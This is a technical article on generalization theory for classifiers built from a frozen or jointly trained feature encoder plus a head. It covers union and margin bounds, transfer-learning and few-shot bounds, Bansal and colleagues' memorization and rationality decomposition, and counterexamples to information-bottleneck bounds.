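# Generalization theory for frozen feature extractors and for jointly trained networks

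## Frozen encoders, joint training and what a generalization bound says

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. A learning algorithm builds it from a sample of labelled examples, but its users mostly care about inputs outside that sample. In generalization theory, a part of statistics and computer science, researchers try to prove limits on the classifier's errors on those inputs. Many theorems about deep networks cover only the last stage of the network and assume that everything before it was fixed independently of the labelled examples. That assumption is false for most deep networks, because the same examples are used to train every layer.

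It helps to write the network as two functions, one applied after the other:

$$f(x) = g(\varphi(x)).$$

The encoder φ turns an input into a list of numbers, called its features or its representation. ResNet image encoders return 512 or 2,048 numbers, depending on the model. The head g turns the features into a prediction. The head is usually linear. It computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the highest sum.

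### Where the encoder comes from

A theorem about the head is worth more or less depending on the history of φ, and there are four histories to keep apart.

| Case | How φ comes about | What φ has taken from the labelled sample |
|---|---|---|
| Independent encoder | Training on other data (or no training at all), then frozen | Nothing |
| Label-free encoder | Training on the sample's own inputs without their labels, then frozen | The inputs |
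| Fine-tuned encoder | Pretrained weights, which go on training together with a new head | Inputs and labels, from a starting point that owes nothing to either |
| Jointly trained encoder | Random weights, which train together with the head | Inputs and labels |

*Empirical Evaluation and Theoretical Analysis for Representation Learning* (Nozawa and Sato, 2022), a survey, gives the standard definitions. In the frozen protocol, training minimises the loss over the head g alone and keeps the encoder φ fixed; with a linear g, this is a linear probe. In fine-tuning, training minimises the same loss over both g and φ, with φ starting from its pretrained weights. Nozawa and Sato also note that the head can be trained on the same data set as the encoder, as it is in dozens of the studies in their tables. Freezing an encoder therefore does not make it independent of the data used to train the head.

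Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning and joint training from scratch minimise the same training loss and differ only in their initial weights. This difference matters a good deal in practice. They cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, rose from 94% to 98% when it started from weights pretrained on unlabelled images instead of random ones. But a generalization bound that depends only on which functions the network can represent is the same for both methods.

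### The generalization gap

R(f) is the probability that a classifier f misclassifies a new example, and R̂(f) is the fraction of the n training examples that it misclassifies. The generalization gap is R(f) − R̂(f). A generalization bound is a theorem that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, this gap is at most ε. If many people each drew their own n examples and ran the same procedure, the gap would exceed ε for at most a fraction δ of them, on average. The theory assumes that training and new examples are independent draws from the same distribution.

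The error can be large even when the gap is small. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies CIFAR-10 images by a vote among the nearest neighbours in a ResNet-18's feature space. With random, untrained weights, the error was 63.3% and was guaranteed to be at most 65.8%. With a pretrained ResNet-18, the error was 18.0% and the guarantee 20.1%. The two guarantees are about equally tight, and all the improvement comes from the features. Better features are the reason to train an encoder, even if training makes the guarantee harder to get.

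### From one classifier to many

Start with a single classifier that someone fixed before seeing the sample. Each training example then yields a 0 or a 1 (right or wrong), the n results are independent, and their expected value is R(f). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of such results can fall below its expectation:

$$\Pr\left(R(f) > \hat R(f) + s\right) \le e^{-2ns^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for s gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

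$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, then ln 20 is about 3.0, dividing by 20,000 gives 0.00015, and the square root is 0.0122, so the gap is at most about 1.2 percentage points. This bound doesn't depend on the size of f, so it is the same for a network with a billion weights as for a rule with one. Halving the bound requires four times as many examples.

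Test sets work for the same reason. CIFAR-10 reserves 10,000 images for testing, and any network trained without them counts as fixed in advance relative to those images, however its encoder was obtained. The difficulty arises only with the training sample, because the inequality does not apply to a classifier that an algorithm selected using the data, as Alquier (2021) stresses in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*.

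The formula for one classifier can fail badly when applied to the best of many. Suppose a thousand classifiers guess at random between two classes and are all tested on the same 100 examples. Each has a true error of 50%, but the luckiest will typically get only about 34 wrong, a gap of 16 percentage points. The formula allows a gap of only 12 points.

The repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With M candidate classifiers, the chance that any of them has a gap above s is at most M times the earlier limit. Solving again gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all M candidates at once,

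$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Because the inequality holds for every candidate simultaneously, it holds for whichever one training produces. For the thousand guessers, the limit is 22 points, which covers the 16. Alquier attributes the extra ln M to having to learn which of the M predictors is best. It grows slowly at first. With n = 10,000, a million candidates raise the limit only from 1.2 points to 2.9. But ln M has to stay small compared with n. Otherwise, the limit passes 100% and the bound is vacuous, meaning that it adds no information.

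This kind of proof works by uniform convergence, meaning that it limits the gap for every function in a set at once. Counting functions does not work for infinite sets, such as all linear heads with real-valued weights, so the theory replaces ln M with a measure of capacity. For two classes, the usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which functions in the set can assign every possible combination of labels. The central theorem, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) present it in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, is that a set has uniform convergence for every data distribution exactly when its capacity is finite, and that a smaller capacity gives a stronger guarantee. Capacity is not the same as the number of parameters; the sine curves sin(αx), which they mention, have a single parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension.

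### What independence buys

If φ is independent of the labelled sample, then replacing every training input x with its features φ(x) gives pairs of features and labels that are still independent draws from one distribution. A new labelled input passed through the same φ is also a draw from that distribution. This is the original problem with features in place of inputs, and only the head is left to choose. So M is the number of possible heads, which is far smaller than the number of possible whole networks, and φ adds nothing to the bound even if it has a billion weights.

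If φ depends on the training sample, this argument fails at its first step. Because new inputs had no influence on φ, their features may no longer have the same distribution as those of the training inputs.

Suppose two classes are equally common and training returns an encoder φ with φ(x) = +1 if x is a training input from class A, −1 if it is one from class B, and 0 otherwise. A head that reads off the sign makes no training errors. New photographs almost never match training inputs exactly, so they get the feature 0 and the head is wrong half the time. A bound that treats φ as given and the head as fixed in advance would limit the gap between training and test error to 1.2 percentage points at n = 10,000, but the real gap is 50 points. A valid union bound has to cover every pair of encoder and head that training could have returned.

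An encoder trained without labels on the same images as the head is an intermediate case. Its features could still reveal which images it was trained on, so the features of training images and new images may differ in distribution. But because its training used no labels, it cannot separate the classes any better than the images themselves allow. Given the images, the labels are still fresh draws, so a bound on the head holds for new labels on the same images, but it does not cover new images. Training the encoder and the head on separate data removes this problem but leaves less data for each.

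In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023), Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues report that a bound Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured for trained networks in 2019 rested on an argument that implicitly treated the encoder as fixed and independent of the training data. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove one theorem for an independent encoder and another for an encoder trained on the same data. The bound in the second theorem has an additional term for the information the encoder has taken from that data.

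The recent guarantees by Göring and colleagues are divided in the same way. For an independent encoder, they measure the error of the nearest-neighbour vote on held-out examples, add a Hoeffding-style margin, and use a union bound to account for choosing among seven neighbourhood sizes. For a network trained on the task, they need two more terms, which measure how often the vote disagrees with the network and how often the network disagrees with a copy trained on part of the data. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee is 2.1 points above the measured error for a pretrained, frozen ResNet-18 and 8.0 points above it for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The comparison is not exact, since the first guarantee is for the vote and the second is for the network itself, but it gives an idea of how much looser a good method's guarantee becomes when the encoder is not independent.

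### How the labels reach the encoder

The memorising encoder above is contrived. Ordinary gradient descent also ties φ to the labels, though, and one formula is enough to see how. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, work out how the features of any input x change in one training step under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. For a linear head it reads

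$$\varphi_{t+1}(x) - \varphi_t(x) \approx \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_t(x,x_i)\,V_t^{\top}\,(e_{y_i} - p_i).$$

Here η is the step size and V is the matrix of head weights, with one row per class. The vector e has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and p holds the probabilities the network currently assigns to the classes, so their difference is the error on the label. K is the encoder's tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a step on the training input xᵢ moves the features of x.

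With three classes, the first one correct, and current probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the error is (0.3, −0.2, −0.1). Ignoring K, this example pushes the features towards the head's weights for class one, with strength 0.3, and away from its weights for the other two. The encoder's update therefore depends on both the current head and the current label error. The features do not move in that step if the head weights are all zero, and they never move if the encoder is frozen. If the head already fits the labels well, the features barely move. Consistent with this, Ren and colleagues found that features changed less during fine-tuning the longer the head had first been trained alone.

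The factor K produces the mismatch between training inputs and new ones. For a linear encoder, K is the inner product of x and xᵢ, so an input orthogonal to all the training inputs keeps its features unchanged while the features of the training inputs shift. Kumar and colleagues derive this for squared loss and call it feature distortion. It can arise after a few steps of gradient descent, even if the encoder has not memorised the training data.

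### Random labels

The formula works the same way for wrong labels as for right ones. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reports a well-known experiment in which the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 were given random labels. A small version of the Inception image network fitted 100% of them, with 9.78% accuracy on the test images, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels and the same settings, it also reached 100% in training, and 85.75% on the test images. On ImageNet, with more than a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. A bound that depends only on the size of the network and the sample, and that holds for any distribution of the data, has to allow for the 90-point gap between training and test accuracy on random labels, so it cannot guarantee a smaller gap for the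 network trained on the true labels.

Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the same training procedure also reached the memorising networks. The experiment therefore counts against the natural reply that gradient descent reaches only a small part of what a network can represent, and that this smaller set has modest capacity. They also give a short argument from noise. If even the best possible classifier errs on a fraction q of new examples, then a network with no training errors has a gap of at least q between its training error and its error on new examples, however large the sample. A uniform convergence bound for a set of finite capacity, by contrast, shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. The classical theorems remain true, but their premise of a set with limited capacity does not hold for these networks.

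The two CIFAR-10 runs used the same architecture, optimizer and number of examples, yet the gap rose from 14 points to 90. In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) therefore ask which property of the data set controls the gap, and they doubt that uniform convergence can answer this. Much of the field has since moved away from guarantees of this type. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe an emerging theory that follows the training process and puts accurate predictions of average behaviour ahead of rigorous worst-case bounds.

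## Guarantees proved for frozen encoders

### Counting heads instead of networks

If the encoder is independent of the labelled sample, even the plain union bound can give a usable number. A ResNet-18 encoder returns 512 features. A linear head for two classes has one weight per feature and predicts the sign of the weighted sum. At 8 bits per weight the head takes up 4,096 bits, so there are at most 2 to the power 4,096 different heads, and ln M is 4,096 × 0.693, or about 2,839. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit on the gap is

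$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2{,}839 + 3}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.17.$$

So the gap is at most about 17 percentage points, whichever head training picks.

Joint training can return any setting of all 11.7 million weights of the ResNet-18. At 8 bits per weight, ln M is about 65 million, and the same formula gives a limit of about 2,550 points, which is vacuous. Bringing the limit down to even 100 points would take about 32 million labelled examples.

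Choosing between encoders weakens the guarantee very little. If someone tries a thousand public encoders on the sample and keeps the best, M grows a thousandfold and ln M grows by about 7, which is small next to 2,839. But each of the thousand must have been trained without the sample.

Even with a frozen encoder, counting weights doesn't always give a useful limit. A head for ten classes has 5,120 weights, and its limit is 53 points. An ImageNet head with 1,000 classes and 2,048 features has two million weights, and its limit is above 200 points even with ImageNet's 1.2 million images.

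### Limiting the length of the weight vector

The count charges the same for a weight whether or not the head makes much use of it. A classical alternative charges for the length of the weight vector w instead. Suppose that this length is at most B and that every feature vector has length at most R. To measure the capacity of these heads, replace the labels with coin flips σᵢ of +1 or −1 and ask how well the best head can match them:

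$$\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{\|w\|\le B}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, w^{\top}\varphi(x_i) = \frac{B}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\varphi(x_i)\Big\| \le \frac{BR}{\sqrt n}.$$

The equality holds because the best w points in the same direction as the sum of the flipped feature vectors. The inequality holds because the flipped vectors mostly cancel, so their sum has an average length of at most R√n rather than Rn.

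A standard theorem turns this capacity into a bound on the error. Call a training example safe if the head gets it right with a score of at least γ, and let R̂_γ be the fraction of training examples that are not safe. With probability at least 1 − δ, every head with weights of length at most B satisfies

$$R(f) \le \hat R_\gamma(f) + \frac{2BR}{\gamma\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

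For features of length 1, B = 10, γ = 1 and n = 50,000, the last two terms add up to 9.5 points. They do not depend on the number of features, so the total is the same for 2,048 features as for 512. However, the bound counts a correctly classified example as an error if its score is too close to zero.

The coin flips cancel because the encoder is fixed. If training can also choose φ, the supremum is taken over encoders as well, and a flexible enough encoder can align its features with the flips. Zhang and colleagues' network did essentially this when it fitted random labels perfectly.

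### Paying for the encoder with other data

Neither bound covers the quality of the features. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, work out what it costs to learn good features from other tasks. They consider T training tasks with N examples each. The tasks share one unknown encoder, but each has its own head. The learner fits an encoder and T heads together on all NT examples, then freezes the encoder and fits a new head on n fresh examples of a new task. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error on the new task exceeds the best achievable error by at most

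$$\frac1\nu\sqrt{\frac{C_\varphi + T\,C_g}{NT}} + \sqrt{\frac{C_g}{n}}.$$

Here C_φ and C_g measure the complexity of the sets of possible encoders and heads. The n new examples are needed only to learn the head, because the encoder is learned from the data of all the other tasks. Learning the new task in isolation would give an error bound of about the square root of (C_φ + C_g)/n, which is much larger when n is small and the encoder is complex.

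The number ν measures the diversity of the training tasks. If none of the T tasks depends on some feature, an encoder that gets this feature wrong can fit them as well as the true encoder does, but it will do badly on a new task that depends on the feature. Tripuraneni and colleagues compare each candidate encoder's average excess error on the training tasks with its worst excess error on any new task of interest, using the best possible head in each case. The tasks have diversity ν if, for every candidate encoder, the worst error is at most 1/ν times the average, plus a small allowance. For linear heads on r features, ν depends on how evenly the weight vectors of the T heads cover all r directions.

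The simplest example is logistic regression on d-dimensional inputs, where the encoder is a projection onto r dimensions. If the training tasks are plentiful and diverse, the error bound for a new task with n labelled examples scales as √(r/n) instead of √(d/n). With d = 10,000 and r = 10, the new task needs a thousandth as many labelled examples for the same bound. But the theorem requires N, the number of examples per training task, to be at least a constant times d, so every training task needs many more examples than the new one.

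An earlier bound by Maurer and colleagues (2016) has an encoder term that shrinks only as the number of tasks grows, however many examples each task has. This fits practice poorly, because most pretraining uses a few tasks with a lot of data. Tripuraneni and colleagues get a term that shrinks as the total number of examples, NT, grows, but they have to assume diversity, the same input distribution for every task, and a true encoder in the set being searched.

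I read Tripuraneni and colleagues' result as a statement about scaling, since the training-phase theorem has a constant of 4,096 in front of the complexity terms. The result also doesn't solve the problem of joint training, because the encoder and the T heads are trained jointly on the earlier tasks, and for a deep network C_φ involves a product of weight limits over all the layers. The examples needed to offset this term come from another data set, where they may be easier to obtain. The paper leaves fine-tuning to future work.

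*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a comparable theorem by Duan and colleagues for contrastive pretraining, in which an encoder learns from pairs of inputs marked as similar or dissimilar. The head is a small neural network with a limit K on the size of its weights, fitted on n labelled examples that are independent of the N pretraining pairs. The statistical error term for the head is K log n/√n, which corresponds to BR/√n above. A larger K lets the head get closer to the ideal one but also amplifies any error in the encoder.

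With the best K and plentiful pretraining data, the excess error shrinks at the rate

$$n^{-1/2} + n^{-\beta/(D+3)},$$

where D is the number of features and β is the smoothness of the ideal head. For β = 1 and two features, halving the slower term takes 32 times as many labelled examples. For 512 features it takes 2 to the power 515 times as many, a number with 156 digits. The rate is this slow because the theorem allows any smooth function as the ideal head, not only a linear one. The theorem also assumes that one ideal encoder determines both which pairs are similar and what the labels of the later task are.

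### New classes from a handful of examples

Many encoders are pretrained on a single task with many classes, such as ImageNet, and their users want to recognise new classes from perhaps five examples each. Galanti, György and Hutter (2022) prove a bound for this situation in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*. Their head averages the features of the n examples of each new class and assigns an input to the class with the nearest average.

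The bound rests on how tightly the encoder clusters each class. For classes i and j with mean features μᵢ and μⱼ, the measure is

$$V_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_i}{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2},$$

where Varᵢ is the average squared distance of the features of class i from their mean. A short argument connects V to the error. If the head knows the exact means, it mistakes an input of class i for class j only if the input's features lie at least half the distance between the means away from μᵢ. By Chebyshev's inequality, that happens with probability at most 4V. So if V is 0.01, at most 4% of class i ends up on the wrong side.

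Classifiers trained for a long time tend to have a small V on their training data, because the features of each class contract towards their mean. This is part of a phenomenon called neural collapse. Galanti and colleagues have to get from the training images of the old classes to new images, and from the old classes to new ones. For the second step they treat classes as data points: the L old classes and the k new ones are all independent draws from one distribution over classes. With N training images per old class, the expected error on the new classes is then at most of the order of

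$$k\,\bar V + \frac{k\sqrt q\,A B}{\Lambda}\left(\frac{n^2}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt L}\right),$$

again without constants and logarithms. V̄ is the average of V over pairs of old classes in the training data, q is the depth of the encoder, A is the product of the norms of its weight matrices, B is the length of the largest input and Λ is the smallest distance between two class means. As L and N grow, the second part vanishes even if n stays at five, provided that A does not grow too fast. An earlier version of the argument, *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021), relied on the average of V over new classes. Galanti and colleagues point out that this average can be infinite, since with infinitely many possible classes some means can lie arbitrarily close together.

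Galanti and colleagues describe their result as the first transfer bound that is non-vacuous with few examples, and also as typically loose. Both descriptions are fair if "non-vacuous" refers to the limit of many classes. One of their lemmas has a term with the constant 355. If there are two new classes, the encoder has 18 layers and 512 features, and the ratio of norms to margin is 1 (a very favourable value), this term alone puts the bound on the error at about 12,800% with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The term falls below 100% at about 41 million classes. The factor n² is also odd, because it makes the bound looser as the new classes get more examples. They attribute it to their method of proof.

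Self-supervised encoders, which learn from inputs without labels, are a harder case for this theory because their training doesn't push down the total variance within a class. V can therefore be large even when a linear head does well. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) replaces the total variance with the variance along the line between the two class means. Chebyshev's inequality still applies, because only variation along that line can move an input past the midpoint. If the variance is equal in all of 512 directions, the new measure is 512 times smaller than V. The total variance still matters when n is small, because it adds error to the estimated means. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses the same measure to explain that such encoders can adapt to new classes from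 few labels because much of the remaining variance lies in directions that don't separate classes, such as those associated with image augmentations.

### Exact error formulas

Upper bounds can be far above the real error. For linear heads on fixed features, researchers have also derived formulas for the error itself, which become exact as the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion. In *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory*, Moakher, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) derive one for a wide range of frozen encoders, from deep networks with random weights to echo-state networks, which are recurrent networks with fixed internal weights. They find that a linear echo-state network is equivalent to ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) in which the influence of past inputs decays exponentially. In their experiments, this network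 outperformed ordinary ridge regression when examples were few and the task needed only a short memory.

Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, include the pretraining in the calculation. Their encoder is a principal component analysis of unlabelled data: it finds the directions in which the inputs vary most and keeps the top p of them as features. The head is a linear regression on n separate labelled examples. In the simplest case, the p features keep everything relevant to the labels, and the labels contain noise of variance σ². For p < n, their formulas then reduce to

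$$\text{training error} = \sigma^2\left(1-\frac pn\right), \qquad \text{error on new data} = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-p/n}.$$

With 1,000 labelled examples and 100 features, the training error is 0.90σ² and the test error is 1.11σ². With 900 features, they are 0.1σ² and 10σ². The encoder is fixed and perfectly good in both cases, so the entire gap comes from fitting the head.

In general, a small p also discards some of the signal, and Njaradi and colleagues calculate the best compromise. When unlabelled data are abundant and labels are scarce, the smallest representation is best. When pretraining data are scarce, the top directions are unreliable, so keeping more of them is better. They saw similar behaviour in autoencoders and in linear probes on pretrained language models.

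Independence matters even in this linear model. Classical principal component regression uses the same inputs for the principal component analysis and the regression. Njaradi and colleagues stress that this changes both the error and the best number of features, even though the encoder never sees a label.

Formulas of this kind have also worked for some real networks. *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features* (2024) reports good overall agreement for a three-layer network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, when only the last layer was refitted and the statistics of the features were estimated from data. *More Than a Toy* (2022) tests a simpler tool from the 1970s, generalised cross-validation, which in its most basic form divides the training error by (1 − p/n)². In the example with 900 features, this gives the correct value, 0.1σ²/0.01 = 10σ². *More Than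 a Toy* found it accurate on features from residual networks, both pretrained and with random weights, including cases where formulas based on norms did poorly, such as a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-100. Generalised cross-validation gives an estimate, not a guarantee, but these results suggest that the error of a head on frozen features is fairly predictable from the training data alone.

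### An encoder that has seen the images but not the labels

The encoder is often pretrained on the same data used to train the head. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *For Self-Supervised Learning, Rationality Implies Generalization, Provably*, study this case for image encoders pretrained without labels. Their bound depends on the complexity of the head but not that of the encoder, even though the encoder may have memorised every training image.

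They start from a thought experiment that is also easy to run. Replace a small fraction η of the training labels with random ones, leave the encoder as it is, and fit the head again. Then compare four accuracies, all measured against the correct labels:

- Train, the accuracy on the training images after fitting on clean labels
- Train(η), the accuracy on the training images after fitting on the noisy labels
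- NTrain(η), the accuracy of that second head on just the images whose labels the noise changed
- Test, the accuracy of the first head on new images

The generalization gap splits into three differences:

$$\text{Train}-\text{Test} = \underbrace{\text{Train}-\text{Train}(\eta)}_{\text{robustness}} + \underbrace{\text{Train}(\eta)-\text{NTrain}(\eta)}_{\text{memorization}} + \underbrace{\text{NTrain}(\eta)-\text{Test}}_{\text{rationality}}.$$

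Bansal and colleagues count a negative difference as zero, which turns the equation into an upper bound. One of their encoders is a ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image. On CIFAR-10 with η = 5%, its robustness gap was 0.22 points, its memorization gap 0.78 and its rationality gap 0.97, which add up to its generalization gap of 1.97 points.

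The robustness gap is how much a little label noise worsens the fit. The memorization gap is how much worse the head does on the training images with wrong labels than on the training images overall. A network that fits every label gets all the mislabelled images wrong, so its memorization gap is close to 100 points. A positive rationality gap means that a cat image labelled "dog" in training is more likely to be recognised as a cat than a cat image that was not in the training set. Bansal and colleagues call this irrational because training on an image with the wrong label should not work better than leaving the image out.

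Their theorem concerns the memorization gap:

$$\text{memorization gap} \le \frac1\eta\sqrt{\frac{C}{2n}},$$

where C measures the complexity of the head. The proof goes as follows.

1. Fix the training images and their correct labels. The encoder never receives labels, so the noise cannot affect the features.
2. Pick a training image at random. Let Z be 1 if the head fitted on noisy labels classifies it correctly, and let B be 1 if the noise changed its label. The memorization gap is the average of Z minus the average of Z given B = 1.
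3. If Z and B were independent, this difference would be zero. Pinsker's inequality limits it when they are nearly independent, to √(I/2)/η. Here I is the mutual information of Z and B, the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. The division by η is needed because only a fraction η of the images has B = 1.
4. With the features fixed, the noise can influence the predictions only through the head. The changes to different labels are independent, so the information that the predictions carry about each of them, summed over all n images, cannot exceed the information needed to describe the head. Hence I is at most C/n.

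Step 1 fails for joint training and fine-tuning because the noisy labels then change the features too, so C would have to include whatever the encoder had learned about the labels. Bansal and colleagues explicitly exclude fine-tuning.

The choice of C strongly affects the bound. A ten-class head on 512 features at 8 bits per weight has a description length of about 28,000 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). With n = 50,000 and η = 0.05, this gives a bound of more than 1,000 points. Bansal and colleagues therefore use a smaller measure, which the theorem also allows. It is n times the mutual information between the head's deviation from the correct label and the noise in the label it was given. They estimate it by repeating the noisy experiment, 20 times for CIFAR-10 and 50 times for ImageNet. For the SimCLR encoder above, the bound of 15.75 points corresponds to a C of about 6 nats.

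### Why the rationality assumption is needed

The theorem does not bound the rationality gap, and Bansal and colleagues give an example in which that gap accounts for nearly all of the generalization gap. They alter a good encoder φ so that it returns φ(x) if x is a training image and a vector of zeros otherwise. A large enough network can do this without seeing any labels. The encoder's outputs on the training images stay the same, so Train, Train(η), NTrain(η) and every measure of the head's complexity do too. On new images the head receives only zeros and can do no better than guess. Altering the SimCLR encoder in this way would lower its test accuracy from 92% to about 10% and raise its rationality gap from 1 point to 83.

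This paper has to rule out encoders that treat training images specially, so it assumes a small rationality gap.

They do offer an argument for the assumption. A training procedure with a large rationality gap is less accurate than it could be, because it can be modified to do better. To classify a new image, the modified procedure puts it into the training set in place of another image, gives it a random label, retrains everything and uses the new prediction. Apart from a term that vanishes for large n, this raises test accuracy by at least the rationality gap. This is easy to see for the altered encoder, since the new image is now a training image and gets its proper features. However, the modified procedure requires a full training run for each prediction, and the argument doesn't prove that any particular encoder has a small gap.

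### The measurements

Bansal and colleagues measured all three gaps for many encoders, with 5% label noise. The table shows some of their results in percentage points. "Augmented" means the head was trained on ten randomly altered copies of each image.

| Encoder and data | Test accuracy | Generalization gap | Memorization gap | Bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, augmented | 67.2 | −7.4 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
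| SimCLR, ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, augmented | 92.0 | −2.9 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| SimCLR, ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 92.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 15.8 |
| AMDIM, own encoder, CIFAR-10 | 87.4 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 70.5 |
| AMDIM, ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 66.3 | 14.7 | 16.6 | 100 |
| SimCLR v2, ResNet-50, ImageNet, augmented | 71.0 | −2.3 | 0.7 | 46.9 |
| SimCLR v2, ResNet-101, ImageNet, augmented | 77.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 47.9 |

The headline figure of 4% on CIFAR-10 comes from the first row, where the encoder's test accuracy is only 67%. The 6.6-point bound for SimCLR is more impressive because that classifier is right 92% of the time. On ImageNet, the bounds of 47 and 48 points are non-vacuous but far above the actual gaps, which are below one point.

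Augmentation tightens the bound because it multiplies n by ten. The copies of an image are not independent of each other, but the proof requires only the label noise to be independent, and each copy gets its own noise. With augmentation, however, training images and new images come from different distributions, so the argument about wasted accuracy no longer applies. For the AMDIM encoder in the fourth row, augmentation cut the bound from 70.5 to 10.3 points, while the rationality gap rose from 0 to 3.4.

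The numbers in the last column are not certificates, because C is an estimate, the theorem limits an average over training runs, and the rationality gap cannot be computed without the test accuracy. Anyone who has measured the test accuracy already knows the generalization gap. The result is more useful for identifying where the gap comes from. If a method is robust and rational, a simple head on an encoder trained without labels cannot have a large generalization gap.

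A repeat of the random-label experiment supports this. When Bansal and colleagues randomised all the CIFAR-10 labels, heads on frozen self-supervised encoders fitted roughly 15 to 25% of them (22% for SimCLR, 18% for AMDIM), whereas Zhang and colleagues' jointly trained network fitted 100%. But failing to fit random labels doesn't guarantee a small generalization gap, because a head on the altered encoder that returns zeros also fails to fit them.

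### When the pretraining data contain the sample

It is often hard to verify that an encoder is independent of the labelled sample. Large encoders learn from web images, and many labelled data sets also contain web images. If the labelled sample is among the pretraining data, the union bound for the head no longer applies as it stands. Kawaguchi and colleagues' theorem for independent encoders and the certificates for heads on DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on web images, also assume independence.

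A small overlap does limited damage. Suppose that a fraction ρ of the labelled sample also went into the pretraining data, and that nobody knows which examples these are. The remaining (1 − ρ)n examples are still independent of the encoder. The head makes at most as many errors on them as on the whole sample, so its error rate on them is at most R̂/(1 − ρ), and

$$R(f) \le \frac{\hat R(f)}{1-\rho} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2(1-\rho)n}}.$$

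For the two-class head from the counting example, with a training error of 5%, the error is guaranteed to be at most 21.9% if none of the sample was in the pretraining data. This bound rises to 22.3% if 3% of the sample was in the pretraining data, and to 33.8% if half of it was. If the whole sample was, there is no guarantee. The calculation also assumes that the overlap is a random part of the sample. Widely copied images are more likely to turn up in a web crawl, so the remaining images may be somewhat unrepresentative.

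The guarantee also depends on what else the encoder was trained on besides the images. If it was trained on images alone, the theorem of Bansal and colleagues applies, even for a complete overlap. But web images often come with captions, and a caption such as "tabby cat on a sofa" effectively gives the label. An encoder could store the captions of the training images and encode them in its features. The bound on the memorization gap would still hold, since the experiment adds its noise later and the captions are independent of it. But the head would do well on mislabelled training images and badly on new ones, which would widen the rationality gap, and no theorem bounds that gap. If the same crawl also included the test images and their captions, the measured rationality gap would look small as well.

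## Counterexamples to applying these guarantees to trained networks

Some bounds for frozen encoders look as if they should carry over to trained ones. One is the bound that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured, which Kawaguchi and colleagues write as

$$R(f)-\hat R(f) \le \sqrt{\frac{2^{I(X;Z)}+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here Z = φ(X) is the feature vector of a random input X, and I(X;Z) is their mutual information in bits. The formula comes from counting the possible heads. An encoder that keeps I bits sorts the inputs into about G = 2^I groups. A two-class head gives each group a label, so there are 2^G possible heads, and ln M in the union bound is about 0.7G. Each bit the encoder discards halves this term.

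The count covers the heads for one encoder but not the choice of encoder. Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, exploit this with an encoder that returns the correct label for each training input. Their example does not specify the encoder's output on other inputs. If that output is a constant, the encoder is the memorising encoder from the first section.

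With two equally common classes, n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and a very large number of possible inputs, Z almost always has the same value, so I(X;Z) is practically 0 and 2^I(X;Z) is practically 1. Since ln 40 is about 3.69, the formula limits the gap to √(4.69/20,000) ≈ 0.0153, or about 1.5 percentage points. The real gap, as before, is 50 points. Measuring the information on the training sample, where the features carry one bit, raises the limit only to 1.7 points.

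The formula isn't quite right for frozen encoders either, because features that carry one bit can have far more than two values. Suppose a frozen encoder returns 0 for 99% of inputs and spreads the other 1% evenly over 2^92 rare values, so that its features carry about one bit. If each rare value has its own arbitrary label, a head can memorise the rare values in the sample but has to guess on new ones. This produces a gap of 0.5 percentage points, which is far less than 50 but more than the 0.17 that the formula allows with a million examples. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues use distributions like this one to show that any valid bound based on the information in fixed features must be much weaker.

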